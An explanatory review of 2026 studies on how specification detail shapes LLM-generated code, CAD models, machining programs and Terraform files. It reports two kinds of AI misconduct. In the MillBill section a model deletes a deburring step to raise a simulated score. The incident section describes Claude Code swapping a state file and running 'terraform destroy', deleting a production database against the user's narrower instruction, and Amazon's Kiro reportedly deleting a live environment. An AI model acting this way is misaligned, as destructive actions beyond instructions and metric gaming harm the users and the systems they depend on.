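Writing every choice into the request would prevent this, but it takes time. To find out which details are worth the effort, researchers have given models the same tasks with more or less detail and counted the mistakes.

### Two tasks and three ways to prepare

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 people to write a short Python program with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a requirements engineering course in the previous five years. Half wrote a function that suggests meeting times, given the day's calendar and the meeting's length. The other half wrote one that checks whether the available resources can satisfy a list of requests.

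For each task, Onagh and Nayebi divided people at random into three equal groups, balanced for Python skill and experience with language models:

- The no-template group started prompting straight away.
- The short-template group first wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria (examples of the form "given this, when that happens, then expect this").
- The full-template group wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints, plus functional requirements, invariants, prohibitions, edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

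An invariant is a property that every valid result must have. For the meeting function, one invariant might be that no suggested time overlaps an existing event.

Everyone wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their program passed them. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

| Average result | No template | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
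| Invariant tests failed | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Constraint tests failed | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Edge-case tests failed | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Tests for unsupported assumptions failed | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Predicted minus actual pass rate | +23 points | +6 points | −22 points |

The full template cut failures by 47% and the short one by 9%, but only one of the 72 programs passed every test. ChatGPT-4o was an old model by late 2026, and a current one would probably have made fewer mistakes with any of the templates.

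The strength of the statistical evidence depends on the analysis. A simple comparison of the three groups gives p < 0.001. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences such as the task, estimated that the full-template group had 0.48 times as many failures as the no-template group. The p-value for that result was 0.029, but it rose to 0.205 after a correction for the number of comparisons, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

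The second analysis is probably too pessimistic. The simple comparison implies that scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 5 tests. The average of 24 people then has a standard error of about 5/√24 ≈ 1 test, so a gap of 10 is very unlikely to be luck. The adjusted estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.93, much wider than expected from that spread. The groups almost certainly differed, but the reason is less clear.

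### What the hidden tests measured

The meeting task asks for times within "typical working hours" but doesn't give the hours. Onagh and Nayebi based the hidden tests partly on the task description and partly on "plausible domain rules" that participants never saw. A program that starts the day at 8:00 satisfies the description but would fail a test based on a 9:00 start. The scores therefore partly measure how well each participant, or ChatGPT, guessed the researchers' unstated rules.

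Onagh and Nayebi sorted the hidden tests into five categories: constraints, invariants, edge cases, tie-breaking and unsupported assumptions. Four of these were headings in the full template, so it also gave people a hint about where to look for problems. A template could do the same in ordinary work, but only if its headings match the mistakes that matter there.

People who fill in a longer template also spend more time thinking about the task. The number and length of their prompts did not explain the full-template group's better results. On average, the prompts in that group included 60% of what their writers had specified, compared with 45% in the short-template group. People who carried over more of their specification failed fewer tests (14.1 against 19.5), but this difference was not significant after adjustment (p = 0.54). The experiment can't separate how the words affected the model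 from how writing them affected the person.

### Which parts went with success

Onagh and Nayebi also compared specifications with and without a given element, using odds ratios, where the odds of success are the number of tests passed divided by the number failed. Functional requirements had an odds ratio of 2.80, invariants and prohibitions 2.62 each, tie-breaking rules 1.99 and exception handling 1.48. Constraints made no reliable difference. Specifications with acceptance criteria had lower odds of success than those without (a ratio of 0.37), which Onagh and Nayebi suggest is because people wrote such criteria more often in harder specifications.

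There is a simpler explanation. Only the short template asked for acceptance criteria, and only the full one asked for functional requirements, invariants and prohibitions. From the average numbers of tests passed and failed, the odds ratio between the full-template and short-template groups is

(21.62/11.38) / (13.33/19.67) ≈ 2.80,

the same as the figure for functional requirements. These ratios mostly repeat the comparison between the two templates, so they can't show which of the full template's headings helped.

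The categories of failed tests are slightly better evidence. Compared with the short template, the full one reduced failures by 54 percentage points on invariant tests but only 17 on edge cases. Both templates asked for constraints, yet the full-template group had a failure rate 20 points lower on constraint tests. The extra headings may have made people think harder about the headings both templates shared.

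### Confidence and later changes

Before learning their results, participants predicted how many hidden tests their programs would pass. The no-template group overestimated its pass rate by 23 points, even though its members had tested their own programs. The full-template group underestimated its pass rate by 22 points. The average errors were nearly the same size, although Onagh and Nayebi describe the full-template group as better calibrated. Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence before a release, though it can lead to unnecessary checks.

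Having a specification may make people more confident without helping them find many more faults. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes a pilot study in which five reviewers looked for faults in AI-generated banking programs. They found 52.5% of the faults with an approved specification and 51.8% without one, but their average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5. The specification let them link 81% of their findings to a particular requirement, but reviews took 48 minutes instead of 27. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion. Perhaps writing a specification makes people notice what they might have missed, while receiving a finished one reassures them.

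In the second half of their experiment, Onagh and Nayebi added a requirement to each task. Friday meetings could not start after 15:00, and a valid allocation had to leave at least one resource unused. Eight of the 72 revised programs then failed tests they had passed before.

| Group | Programs affected | Previously passed tests lost |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 2 of 24 | 2 |
| Short template | 2 of 24 | 9 |
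| Full template | 4 of 24 | 4 |

The losses in the table are calculated from the reported averages. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that full specifications made the damage less severe. That is true compared with the short template, but the affected programs in the no-template group also lost only one test each on average. Eight cases are too few to settle this, and programs that pass more tests to begin with can lose more.

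### Do newer models still need the detail?

In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) tested five models available in September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model wrote code for 50 tasks, once from the task alone and once with the same 267 words of rules placed before the task. One rule requires exact decimal arithmetic for money, because ordinary binary arithmetic gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30000000000000004. Another requires payment code to recognise a repeated request, so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice.

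Nine automated checks found 148 faults without the rules and 23 with them. Faults in handling money fell from 66 to 8, and in handling retries from 32 to 2. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model without the rules, went from 12 faults to 4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44 to 9. In two tasks about dates, the task description already emphasised time zones, and no model made a fault with or without the rules. A rule adds little if the task already includes it or the model follows it by default.

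Dhuri wrote both the rules and the checks, so the experiment mainly shows that models follow these rules when given them. Bandit, an independent security scanner, also reported 11 problems instead of 53. But Dhuri did not test whether the programs worked as intended. Dhuri also did not compare the rules with 267 words of neutral text, so some of the improvement could have come from longer reasoning by the model.

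The InfoQ article reports that, on simple functions, two strong models succeeded 59% of the time when asked only for code, 95% when asked to reason about edge cases first, and 92% when asked to write a specification first. On a harder banking task, a specification raised a weaker model's success by about 21 points and a strong model's by about 2. These are also small pilot results, but they suggest that models can work out some missing details. A model that thinks about edge cases may realise that a list could be empty, but it can't discover by reasoning alone that a particular shop has promised to keep its invoices in the EU.

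### When less detail gave better code

More detail can also lead a model to write incorrect code. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) took programming problems from two standard tests and made the descriptions worse in three ways. HumanEval has 164 problems with very short descriptions. The 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench come from programming contests and include a full explanation, limits on the inputs, format rules and worked examples. Ten models attempted each version once. The table gives the average change in the percentage of problems solved.

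| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one constraint | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Use vaguer words and names | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Add typing and formatting errors | −1.5 points | −0.4 points |

The contest problems were affected less because they contain much of their information more than once. In one, for example, the task is to find the smallest possible total of n distinct positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to k. Akli and colleagues deleted "distinct positive" but left in an example with n = 5 and k = 4, whose answer is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18. If repeats were allowed, five 1s would total only 5, so a model can recover the missing words from the example.

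The small average change also combines losses and gains. Removing a constraint from the LiveCodeBench problems made the average model fail 39 it had solved before and solve 29 it had failed. On HumanEval, the corresponding numbers were 24 and 5.

One of the improved problems asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network with no loops. A traveller who returned to the start would use every road twice. Finishing somewhere else saves the longest path between any two cities, so the answer is

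2 × (total length of the roads) − (longest path).

In the sample, the roads total 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. With the original description, the model subtracted the longest single road, 4, and got 14. Akli and colleagues then removed the line that capped each road's length at a billion, and the model used the right method. They think the large number, together with a warning about overflow, had led it to a shortcut that doesn't work.

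They looked for similar explanations in all 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after losing a constraint:

- In 21 cases, the constraint had prompted code that read the input in the wrong format.
- In 19, it had suggested the wrong algorithm, as with the roads.
- In 9, it had pushed the model towards a faster method that contained a bug.
- In 1, it had recalled an unsuitable ready-made solution.
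- In 4, they found no cause.

Vaguer wording worked in much the same way. Of 52 problems that a small Qwen model solved only after the rewording, Akli and colleagues attributed 14 successes to renamed variables and 14 to more general terms. In one problem, each country's currency could be exchanged for the next country's. Given the original wording, the model worked backwards from the last country, so it missed money that arrived through earlier exchanges. When the description called the currencies "resources", the model worked forwards and got the right answer.

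These explanations are plausible, but Akli and colleagues inferred them by comparing pairs of programs, and almost any change in wording can alter a model's output. Their main evidence for a real effect is that 47 problems (about 4%) were solved by at least two models only after the change and newly failed by none.

Chance could produce much of this overlap. If each model's newly solved problems were scattered at random among the 1,055, removing a constraint would help two or more models on about 31 problems, and vaguer wording would do so on about 58. The actual numbers, before excluding problems that some other model newly failed, were 27 and 69. Some of the improvements are probably real, but the overlap between models is weak evidence for them.

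The results also don't justify leaving out requirements. In 20 of the 27 problems where removing a constraint helped at least two models, the removed constraint was a limit on the size or range of the inputs. Programmers use such limits to judge how fast a program must be, but the limits rarely change the right answer. GPT-5-mini, which initially solved the most LiveCodeBench problems, lost 4 points when constraints were removed, more than any other model.

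### When every attempt agrees

Conflicting results from repeated runs can show that a request left a choice open, as in the Region example. Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Clarity Is Not Assumed*, 2026) found that models often produce conflicting programs from ambiguous descriptions. For example, if the request is for a list "filtered by" a threshold, one program may keep the values above it and another may remove them.

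Often, however, every program makes the same choice. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse, and call it detrimental when the shared choice is wrong. In one of their examples, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the problem's author wanted the largest whole number.

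Richter and Papadakis ran three models ten times on each problem and counted the programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on the test inputs. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results on simple problems with deliberately damaged descriptions. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Description | All ten agreed | All ten agreed and were wrong | Share of agreements that were wrong |
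|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| Incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| Contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |

A damaged description may not contain enough information to identify the right answer, so the errors are not entirely due to the model. But anyone who took agreement among the programs as a sign that the request was clear would have been wrong about every one of these problems. Even with the original descriptions, models wrote ten matching wrong programs for 10% to 16% of the simple problems and 18% to 32% of recent LiveCodeBench problems, depending on the model.

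Tools that ask the user a question only when the samples differ will miss cases where all the samples agree on a wrong answer. More samples help somewhat. With GPT-4.1-mini on the original simple problems, the share of these cases fell from 19.6% with five samples to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25.

Ruling out another interpretation takes far more runs. If the model produces a different one with probability 1%, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only at n = 299. Richter and Papadakis estimate that running each of 378 simple problems 300 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with $1.30 for running each once. Even 300 matching programs would show only that the model almost always produces the same interpretation, which may not be the user's.

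### Which details to write down

Stating every requirement doesn't work well either. In a study of developers' standing instructions, Yang and colleagues found that models given one requirement at a time met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Leaving a requirement out caused a larger drop, 22.6 points on average. But models met about 65% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts even when the prompt didn't state them. A program that searched for the most useful subset of requirements improved Llama's results by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

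These models are from 2024, and newer ones may cope better with long lists. But Dhuri cites a 2026 ETH Zurich study that found instruction files for coding agents did not generally improve the agents' success and added more than 20% to the cost. Dhuri attributes this to most such files describing how a team works rather than what must be true of the finished program. This explanation fits the other results, but nobody has yet tested it directly by putting Dhuri's rules into such a file.

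Content also mattered more than length or layout in other experiments. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) gave models increasingly detailed versions of the same programming problems. The most useful additions were explicit rules for inputs and outputs, edge-case handling, and a breakdown into steps. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught more bugs when it wrote tests from a specification. The improvement came from the specification's content, not its list format.

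A detail is therefore most useful when it changes which results are acceptable and the model probably wouldn't supply it unprompted. Rules that must hold for every result, prohibitions, and facts about the particular business often qualify. If one of these details is especially important, a worked example gives the model a second chance to get it right. Input limits that don't affect the answer and instructions that the model already follows without being told are less useful.

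The request for the invoice store should include "keep the files in the EU" and "nobody may delete an invoice for six years" before any advice on naming or code style. A template with a field for what must never happen might prompt the shop owner to mention deletion, but someone still has to know how long the shop must keep its invoices.

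## Language models at work on CAD, machining and cloud configuration

In machining, CAD and cloud configuration, a language model can write the coordinates or settings itself, or it can make some of the choices and leave the calculations to existing software that applies fixed rules. Several experiments in 2026 measured how well each approach works.

### Dividing the work of machining

The machining program in *MillBill* (November 2026) lets a language model choose operations, cutters and speeds, but never coordinates. A harness, the conventional software around the model, does the geometry and checks the result. The program starts from a finished CAD model, a block of metal and the name of the material, and works in six steps:

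1. A small neural network finds the part's features, such as holes, pockets and slots. The harness measures their dimensions on the CAD model.
2. The harness chooses which sides of the block to cut from.
3. The harness drafts a plan from standard workshop practice and a table of cutting data. The language model may then change the operations, their order, the cutters and the speeds. It has to pick from a library of 75 tools, and the harness keeps speeds within the machine's limits.
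4. The harness calculates the toolpaths, and FreeCAD converts them to G-code.
5. The harness simulates the cutting and compares the result with the design at 600,000 points on the surface.
6. If the result is out of tolerance, the harness makes the obvious corrections, such as another pass where metal remains. It reports the other errors to the model, which picks from a short list of changes, such as a different cutter or a shallower cut. The program makes up to three attempts and keeps the best.

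In the second step, the harness has to allow for the holder that grips the cutter. With a cutter of radius r in a holder of radius R, the holder extends R − r beyond the cutter on every side. Let H be the greatest height of the finished part within that distance of a point, z the height of the point, and L the length of cutter below the holder. The cutter can reach the point only if

H − z ≤ L.

MillBill's holders have a radius of 20 mm, so a holder extends 17 mm beyond a 6 mm cutter.

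The tests used 100 parts from GrabCAD, an online library, and 90 of them required cutting from more than one side. For comparison, three language models worked as agents that read the CAD files and wrote their own code to produce the G-code. MillBill used Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

| System | Surface within 0.1 mm of the design | Cut too deep | Metal left on |
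|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.54% | 2.1% |
| MillBill without the language model | 97.0% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.50% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.76% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% | 38.99% | 53.5% |

On its own, Qwen averaged less than 10.6% of the surface within tolerance, which is the share already within tolerance before any cutting. That average covers only the 82 parts for which it produced a valid program, and it had two rounds of feedback from the simulator. The same model scored 97.4% inside the harness.

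However, the harness scored 97.0% with no language model at all, using its standard plan and automatic corrections. Adding the model improved 43 parts and made 23 worse. The model reduced the area cut too deep only on the ten parts that needed a single setup. On the other 90, that area was 0.46% with the model and 0.45% without it. Most of the expert decisions in this test therefore came from people who wrote down workshop rules and cutting data in advance.

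The comparison with the two leading models is less one-sided than it looks in the table. Astra and Opus each had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator. The missing feedback probably mattered more than the budget, because 98 of Astra's 100 runs finished with an answer. With only one attempt, MillBill scored 95.6%, 1.3 points more than Astra. Astra was ahead at a tolerance of 0.05 mm, with 90.2% against 89.3%.

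A score of 1.1% on one part also lowered Astra's average, which would otherwise be just over 95%. On several other parts, Astra did slightly better than MillBill. The code-writing agents mostly made mistakes when converting coordinates for a part turned on its side or allowing for the size of the tool. Conventional software does these calculations reliably, which supports MillBill's division of labour even though the model added little to the score.

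### What the machining score leaves out

A high average doesn't mean that most parts would be usable. The bracket has a surface area of about 17,300 mm², of which the walls of its two bolt holes make up about 500 mm². A program that cut everything else perfectly but forgot to drill the holes would score

1 − 500/17,300 ≈ 97.1%.

Nobody could bolt that bracket to a wall.

The simulation also leaves out clamping, vibration, tool wear and the bending of the cutter. It doesn't check threads or whether the part fits in the machine. Six of the 100 parts were longer than a typical machining centre can cut. Nobody cut any metal in the experiment, so it can't show how much these omissions matter.

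*MillBill* gives an example of a model improving its score by dropping useful work. The first plan for one part ended with deburring, the removal of sharp edges and scraps of metal left by the cutter. In the simulation, 7.51% of the surface was cut too deep. The model deleted the deburring operation, and the next attempt left 99.92% of the surface within tolerance. Simulated metal has no burrs, so removing the step didn't lower the score, but on a real part someone might have to file the edges by hand. The harness had also skipped an operation to mill rounded edges, because it had no toolpath for that operation.

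MillBill also detects sharp internal corners that no cutter in its library can make, and it doesn't send them to the language model to fix. Someone still has to check with the designer that a rounded corner is acceptable.

### Building the CAD model

Making the CAD model leaves more choices open, including how to build the shape. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) tested 13 combinations of a language model and an agent program on 100 tasks in FreeCAD. The agents had to build a part from a written description, build a part and then a modified version of it, or reconstruct a part from an engineering drawing. The three work at gNucleus AI, which also wrote the scoring software.

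Claude Code with Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score in September 2026. The table compares it with the best system for each type of task.

| Task | Number of tasks | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | Best system | Attempts by all systems that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build from text | 30 | 50.87% | 55.48% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 22.56% |
| Build from text, then modify | 30 | 39.69% | 44.37% (GPT-6 Astra) | 41.54% |
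| Rebuild from a drawing | 40 | 84.66% | 84.66% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 27.50% |
| All | 100 | 61.03% | 61.03% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 30.23% |

The percentages are average scores and don't show how many parts were correct. The scorer gives each part a mark g for its geometry and a mark s for matching the specified dimensions, both between 0 and 1. The task score is

2gs/(g + s),

or zero if either mark is zero. When a task asks for a modified version too, the scorer combines the marks for both versions in the same way. Only 15 of the 100 tasks received a perfect score from any system.

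Some errors lose a lot of credit on this scale. If the bracket's pocket were 0.5 mm too deep, its volume would be wrong by 600 mm³, or about 1%, and it would lose almost all the credit for volume. If a part has at least ten specified dimensions, s drops by 0.1 for each one that is wrong or that the scorer can't find. One task was a plate with 17 triangular openings and 86 dimensions. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 failed on 12 of the dimensions and scored zero, while Fable 5.1 scored 0.999.

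On another task, a connector with forked ends, Fable 5.1 matched all 44 specified dimensions, but its geometry mark was only 0.265, so its score was 2 × 0.265/1.265 ≈ 0.42. The shape may have been wrong somewhere the dimensions didn't describe. But the scorer also compares the centres of the part's faces, and two people can build the same shape with its surface divided into different faces. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an equivalent shape may lose marks this way.

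The high scores for drawings don't show that agents read drawings more easily than text, because the two kinds of task used different parts. All three types of task supplied detailed dimensions, so they mostly tested whether an agent could carry out a precise specification. They give little evidence about how an agent would choose the dimensions missing from a request like "an aluminium bracket with a pocket and two holes".

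Chen and colleagues list other things their checks can't establish, such as whether a factory could make the part or whether the CAD model would still work after later changes. For the modification tasks, an agent may have built the second version from scratch instead of editing the first. The scores come from a single attempt at each task. On the forked connector, Claude Code scored 1.000 with the older Opus 5 and 0.615 with Opus 5.5, even though Opus 5.5 was better overall.

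The way people describe a part can also affect the result. For *Text2CAD-Bench*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote two descriptions of each of 600 parts. One described the shape, such as a rectangular box with a circular opening near one end. The other gave the steps for drawing and extruding it. Both included every dimension. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 did better with descriptions of the shape, though all the models had trouble with complex surfaces.

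This suggests that people needn't tell a model how to construct a part if they can describe the result precisely. But Wang and colleagues had chosen their format for describing shapes after preliminary tests showed that it worked well, so the comparison favours it.

*ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the work much as MillBill does. A language model turns the request into a list of features, dimensions and constraints, then plans the order of construction. The CAD kernel (the part of the software that calculates shapes) builds the model and solves the constraints. The program then checks the result against the list and tries to correct any differences.

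ReliCAD produced a valid model 99.8% of the time. Its average overlap with the correct shape was 0.8753, measured as the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together. Identical shapes score 1. ReliCAD also looks for missing dimensions in a request and fills them in. The final check can show that the part matches the completed list of dimensions, but not whether the customer would have chosen the same ones.

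### Testing what happens after a change

Two CAD models with the same shape can behave differently when someone changes a dimension. Cheng and colleagues checked for this when they tested DIP-CAD, a program that uses GPT-5.6 Sol to build a FreeCAD model from one picture of a part. They increased the depth of every extrusion in each model by 10%, rebuilt the model, and compared the result with a correct model changed in the same way.

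DIP-CAD numbers the edges in the picture so that the language model can refer to a particular one. It also links new sketches to existing geometry. For example, it can fix the centre of a new circle to the centre of an existing hole, so that the circle moves with the hole.

When Cheng and colleagues removed these links, the average overlap with the correct shape on 100 test parts fell only from 0.4733 to 0.4701 at the original dimensions. After the dimensions changed, 89% of the models without links rebuilt without errors, compared with 100% for the full system, so a test of the original shape alone would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

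A part can rebuild without errors and still be the wrong shape. DIP-CAD's average overlap of 0.4733 means that the volume its shapes shared with the correct ones was less than half of the combined volume. It had to estimate every dimension from one picture, so it often preserved relationships in a part that was already the wrong shape.

The test also covers only one kind of change. On the bracket, it would make the plate 13.2 mm thick and the pocket 8.8 mm deep. The width would stay at 100 mm, so the test wouldn't show whether the bolt holes should stay 80 mm apart or move with the ends. Cheng and colleagues changed other dimensions too, but only on one example, and judged the results by eye. Before testing a change in the bracket's width, someone would have to decide where the holes should go.

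### More detail in requests for Terraform

Cloud configuration has more automatic checks than CAD, including scanners that look for insecure settings. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, used two of them in a study from August 2026. They gave seven language models 17 tasks involving AWS storage buckets, encryption keys and networks. Each request came in three versions:

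- The basic version didn't mention security.
- The general version asked for precautions such as encryption and no public access.
- The detailed version listed the scanners' checks and the settings needed to pass them.

Trivy scans files for security problems and grades their severity, and a file passed if it had no problems graded medium or higher. Checkov checks files against a list of recommended practices, and a file passed only if it met all of them. The table gives the number of files that passed for the three commercial models, counting only files that Terraform accepted as valid.

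| Model | Trivy, basic | Trivy, general | Trivy, detailed | Checkov, detailed | Valid files, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 102 | 124 | 31 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 | 2 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 | 2 | 146 |

Few files passed Trivy when the request didn't mention security. A short list of precautions helped all three models, so they could evidently apply settings that they usually left out. It did little for the four smaller open models. One of them, WizardCoder 33B, wrote valid files 77.8% of the time, but none passed Checkov and hardly any passed Trivy.

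GPT-5.4 did worse on Trivy with the detailed request than with the general one, although it produced about as many valid files. Vargas and colleagues attribute this to encrypted logs the model added in response to the extra instructions. The logs created complicated dependencies that Trivy couldn't resolve. In some other files, a log and its encryption key depended on each other, so Terraform couldn't create either first and rejected the file. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the scanner's limitations, but the detailed instructions also led GPT-5.4 to attempt configurations it couldn't always complete.

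Showing models the scanners' findings and asking for a revision sometimes helped. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% across all its original files to 61.4% among the revised ones, but on Checkov it rose only from 0.5% to 2.8%. Vargas and colleagues suggest that many of the problems Checkov flags require changes to several parts of a system at once.

A system can fail Checkov's checks and still be secure. The most common failure was that a bucket didn't send notifications when its contents changed, followed by the lack of a copy in another Region. A small shop might reasonably decide that it doesn't need either. If it had promised to keep its invoices in the EU, a copy in a Region outside the EU would break that promise. A bucket could also pass every check without keeping the invoices for the required number of years.

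The study's test of whether Terraform could produce a plan has a similar problem. It supplied no values for variables, so files failed if they had a variable with no default. This caused 346 of the 413 failures at this stage. Some of these omissions were probably mistakes, especially as models left out defaults more often after seeing an example file that used variables. But leaving out a default can also be a good way to make a person choose a value, such as the number of years to keep each invoice.

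All seven models were older than those leading the field by late 2026. The newer models would probably write valid files more often, but better syntax alone wouldn't be enough to identify the security measures a particular business needs.

### Valid files that don't do what the person wanted

Earlier work had found that making Terraform files valid was easier than making them match a request. In December 2025, Nekrasov and colleagues tested a model on 458 Terraform tasks. At first, only 27.1% of the generated files were both valid and suitable for the task. When the model could look up information about AWS resources and how they connect, 75.3% of the files were valid, but only 62.6% also met the requirements. As the researchers improved this information, the share of valid files kept rising, while agreement with the person's intent levelled off.

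Running the configuration also helps. In *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025) combined GPT-5 with programs that checked each configuration's syntax, security and cost, and tried it out in a test environment. On the original version of the same set of tasks, GPT-5 scored 74.02 with this setup, compared with 54.90 when it could only look up similar examples. Without feedback from the test environment it scored 56.93, so most of the improvement depended on that feedback.

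A trial run can reveal a missing name or an impossible setting, but a system that runs may still be wrong. Grynets and colleagues gave a model only the source code of three applications and asked it to write Docker files for them. Docker packages each program with the software it needs, and its configuration describes how the packages work together. All three applications ran, though one needed a newer version of the programming language Rust. The model correctly identified which programs and databases each application used and how they communicated.

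However, the model consistently left out network segmentation, which keeps parts of a system from contacting each other unnecessarily. For example, a public web page usually has no reason to connect directly to a database. The model also left out the settings for serving web pages to real users instead of developers. The tests still passed, because they only sent requests to the applications and checked the answers. Grynets and colleagues recommend stating such choices in a short specification.

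### When an agent can delete a running system

If a model only writes a file, someone can review it before anything happens, but an agent with permission to run Terraform can also act on its mistakes. Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club's online courses this way on 26 February 2026, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* on his blog, alexeyondata.

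Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he put them in the same Terraform configuration to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left Terraform's state file, its record of the existing system, on the old one. Terraform therefore started to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

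Grigorev asked Claude to identify the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer and told Claude to use it for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then decided to run `terraform destroy` instead of deleting the duplicates individually, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler". He thought this made sense and let it continue.

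The command deletes whatever the state file lists. It ran with the old file, so it deleted the platform's database, network and servers instead of the duplicates listed in the file from the new computer. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and other course records, and its automatic backups disappeared with it.

Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS's support staff found a backup that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

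Terraform behaved predictably throughout. Grigorev's instruction to delete only the duplicates was clear, but Claude chose a command whose effect depended on a file it had just replaced. A preview of the deletion would have listed the database, and Grigorev would probably have recognised it. He blames himself for letting Claude plan and run the changes without a check. He now reviews every plan, runs the commands himself, keeps the state file in AWS, and has backups that Terraform doesn't control.

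Nolan (2026) reported the incident for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Anthropic had not responded to Fortune's request for comment by publication. Nolan notes that users can set Claude Code to ask permission before it acts, but some save time by letting it work without asking.

An outage at Amazon is harder to assess because the company disputes the cause. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management tool had an outage.

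Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It describes the event as brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 Regions. Amazon calls the Financial Times's report of a second outage involving an AI tool "entirely false". Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro used infrastructure as code.

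Both explanations of the December outage could be true. Tighter permissions could have stopped Kiro from deleting the system, and if the Financial Times's sources are right, the engineers had asked for certain changes and Kiro's method of making them was to delete a system that customers were using. Amazon has since required a colleague to review access to live systems.

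## Getting the missing decisions from an expert

By the time a colleague reviews an agent's change, the agent has made most of the choices. An expert can also contribute earlier by answering questions, designing a language with fewer choices, approving a written specification, or writing general principles that a model applies on its own.

| Method | What the expert sees | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
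| Questions | A few open choices | Before or during each job | The expert's time on every job |
| A restricted language | The choices that one kind of job can involve | Once, before the jobs arrive | Designing and maintaining the language |
| A written specification | A description of the whole result | Before each large change | Reading it and keeping it up to date |
| General principles | Invented examples | Before anyone makes a request | Wrong guesses about the particular job |

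### Asking before drawing

*Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ProCAD, which divides the work of making a CAD model between two language models. The first checks the description for dimensions that are missing or contradict each other. If it finds any, it asks all its questions in one message and uses the answers to write a corrected description. The second model turns the corrected description, or the original if it had no such problems, into a program for CadQuery, a Python library for building CAD models.

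Suppose a customer forgets to give the depth of the bracket's plate, and gives its width as 100 mm in one sentence and 120 mm in another. The first model should prompt the customer for the depth and the correct width. A model that wrote the program directly would have to guess both, and the part would look finished even if the guesses were wrong.

To test ProCAD, Yuan and colleagues took complete descriptions of parts and had GPT-5-mini remove a dimension from some of them or add a conflicting one. They also had GPT-5-mini play the customer. The test set had 2,469 descriptions, about half of them altered in this way. The error in the table is the Chamfer distance multiplied by 1,000. Chamfer distance measures how far the surface of the generated part is from the correct one.

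| System | Mean error | Median error | Programs that gave no valid part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no questions | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles | 3.10 | 0.09 | 4.8% |
| ProCAD | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

Claude's errors fell by more than half when it asked questions first. ProCAD had a lower mean error than Claude with questions, but their median errors were close, so most of ProCAD's advantage came from avoiding a few very bad parts. The test favours asking, because Yuan and colleagues kept a damaged description only if the damage made their own program-writing model at least ten times less accurate.

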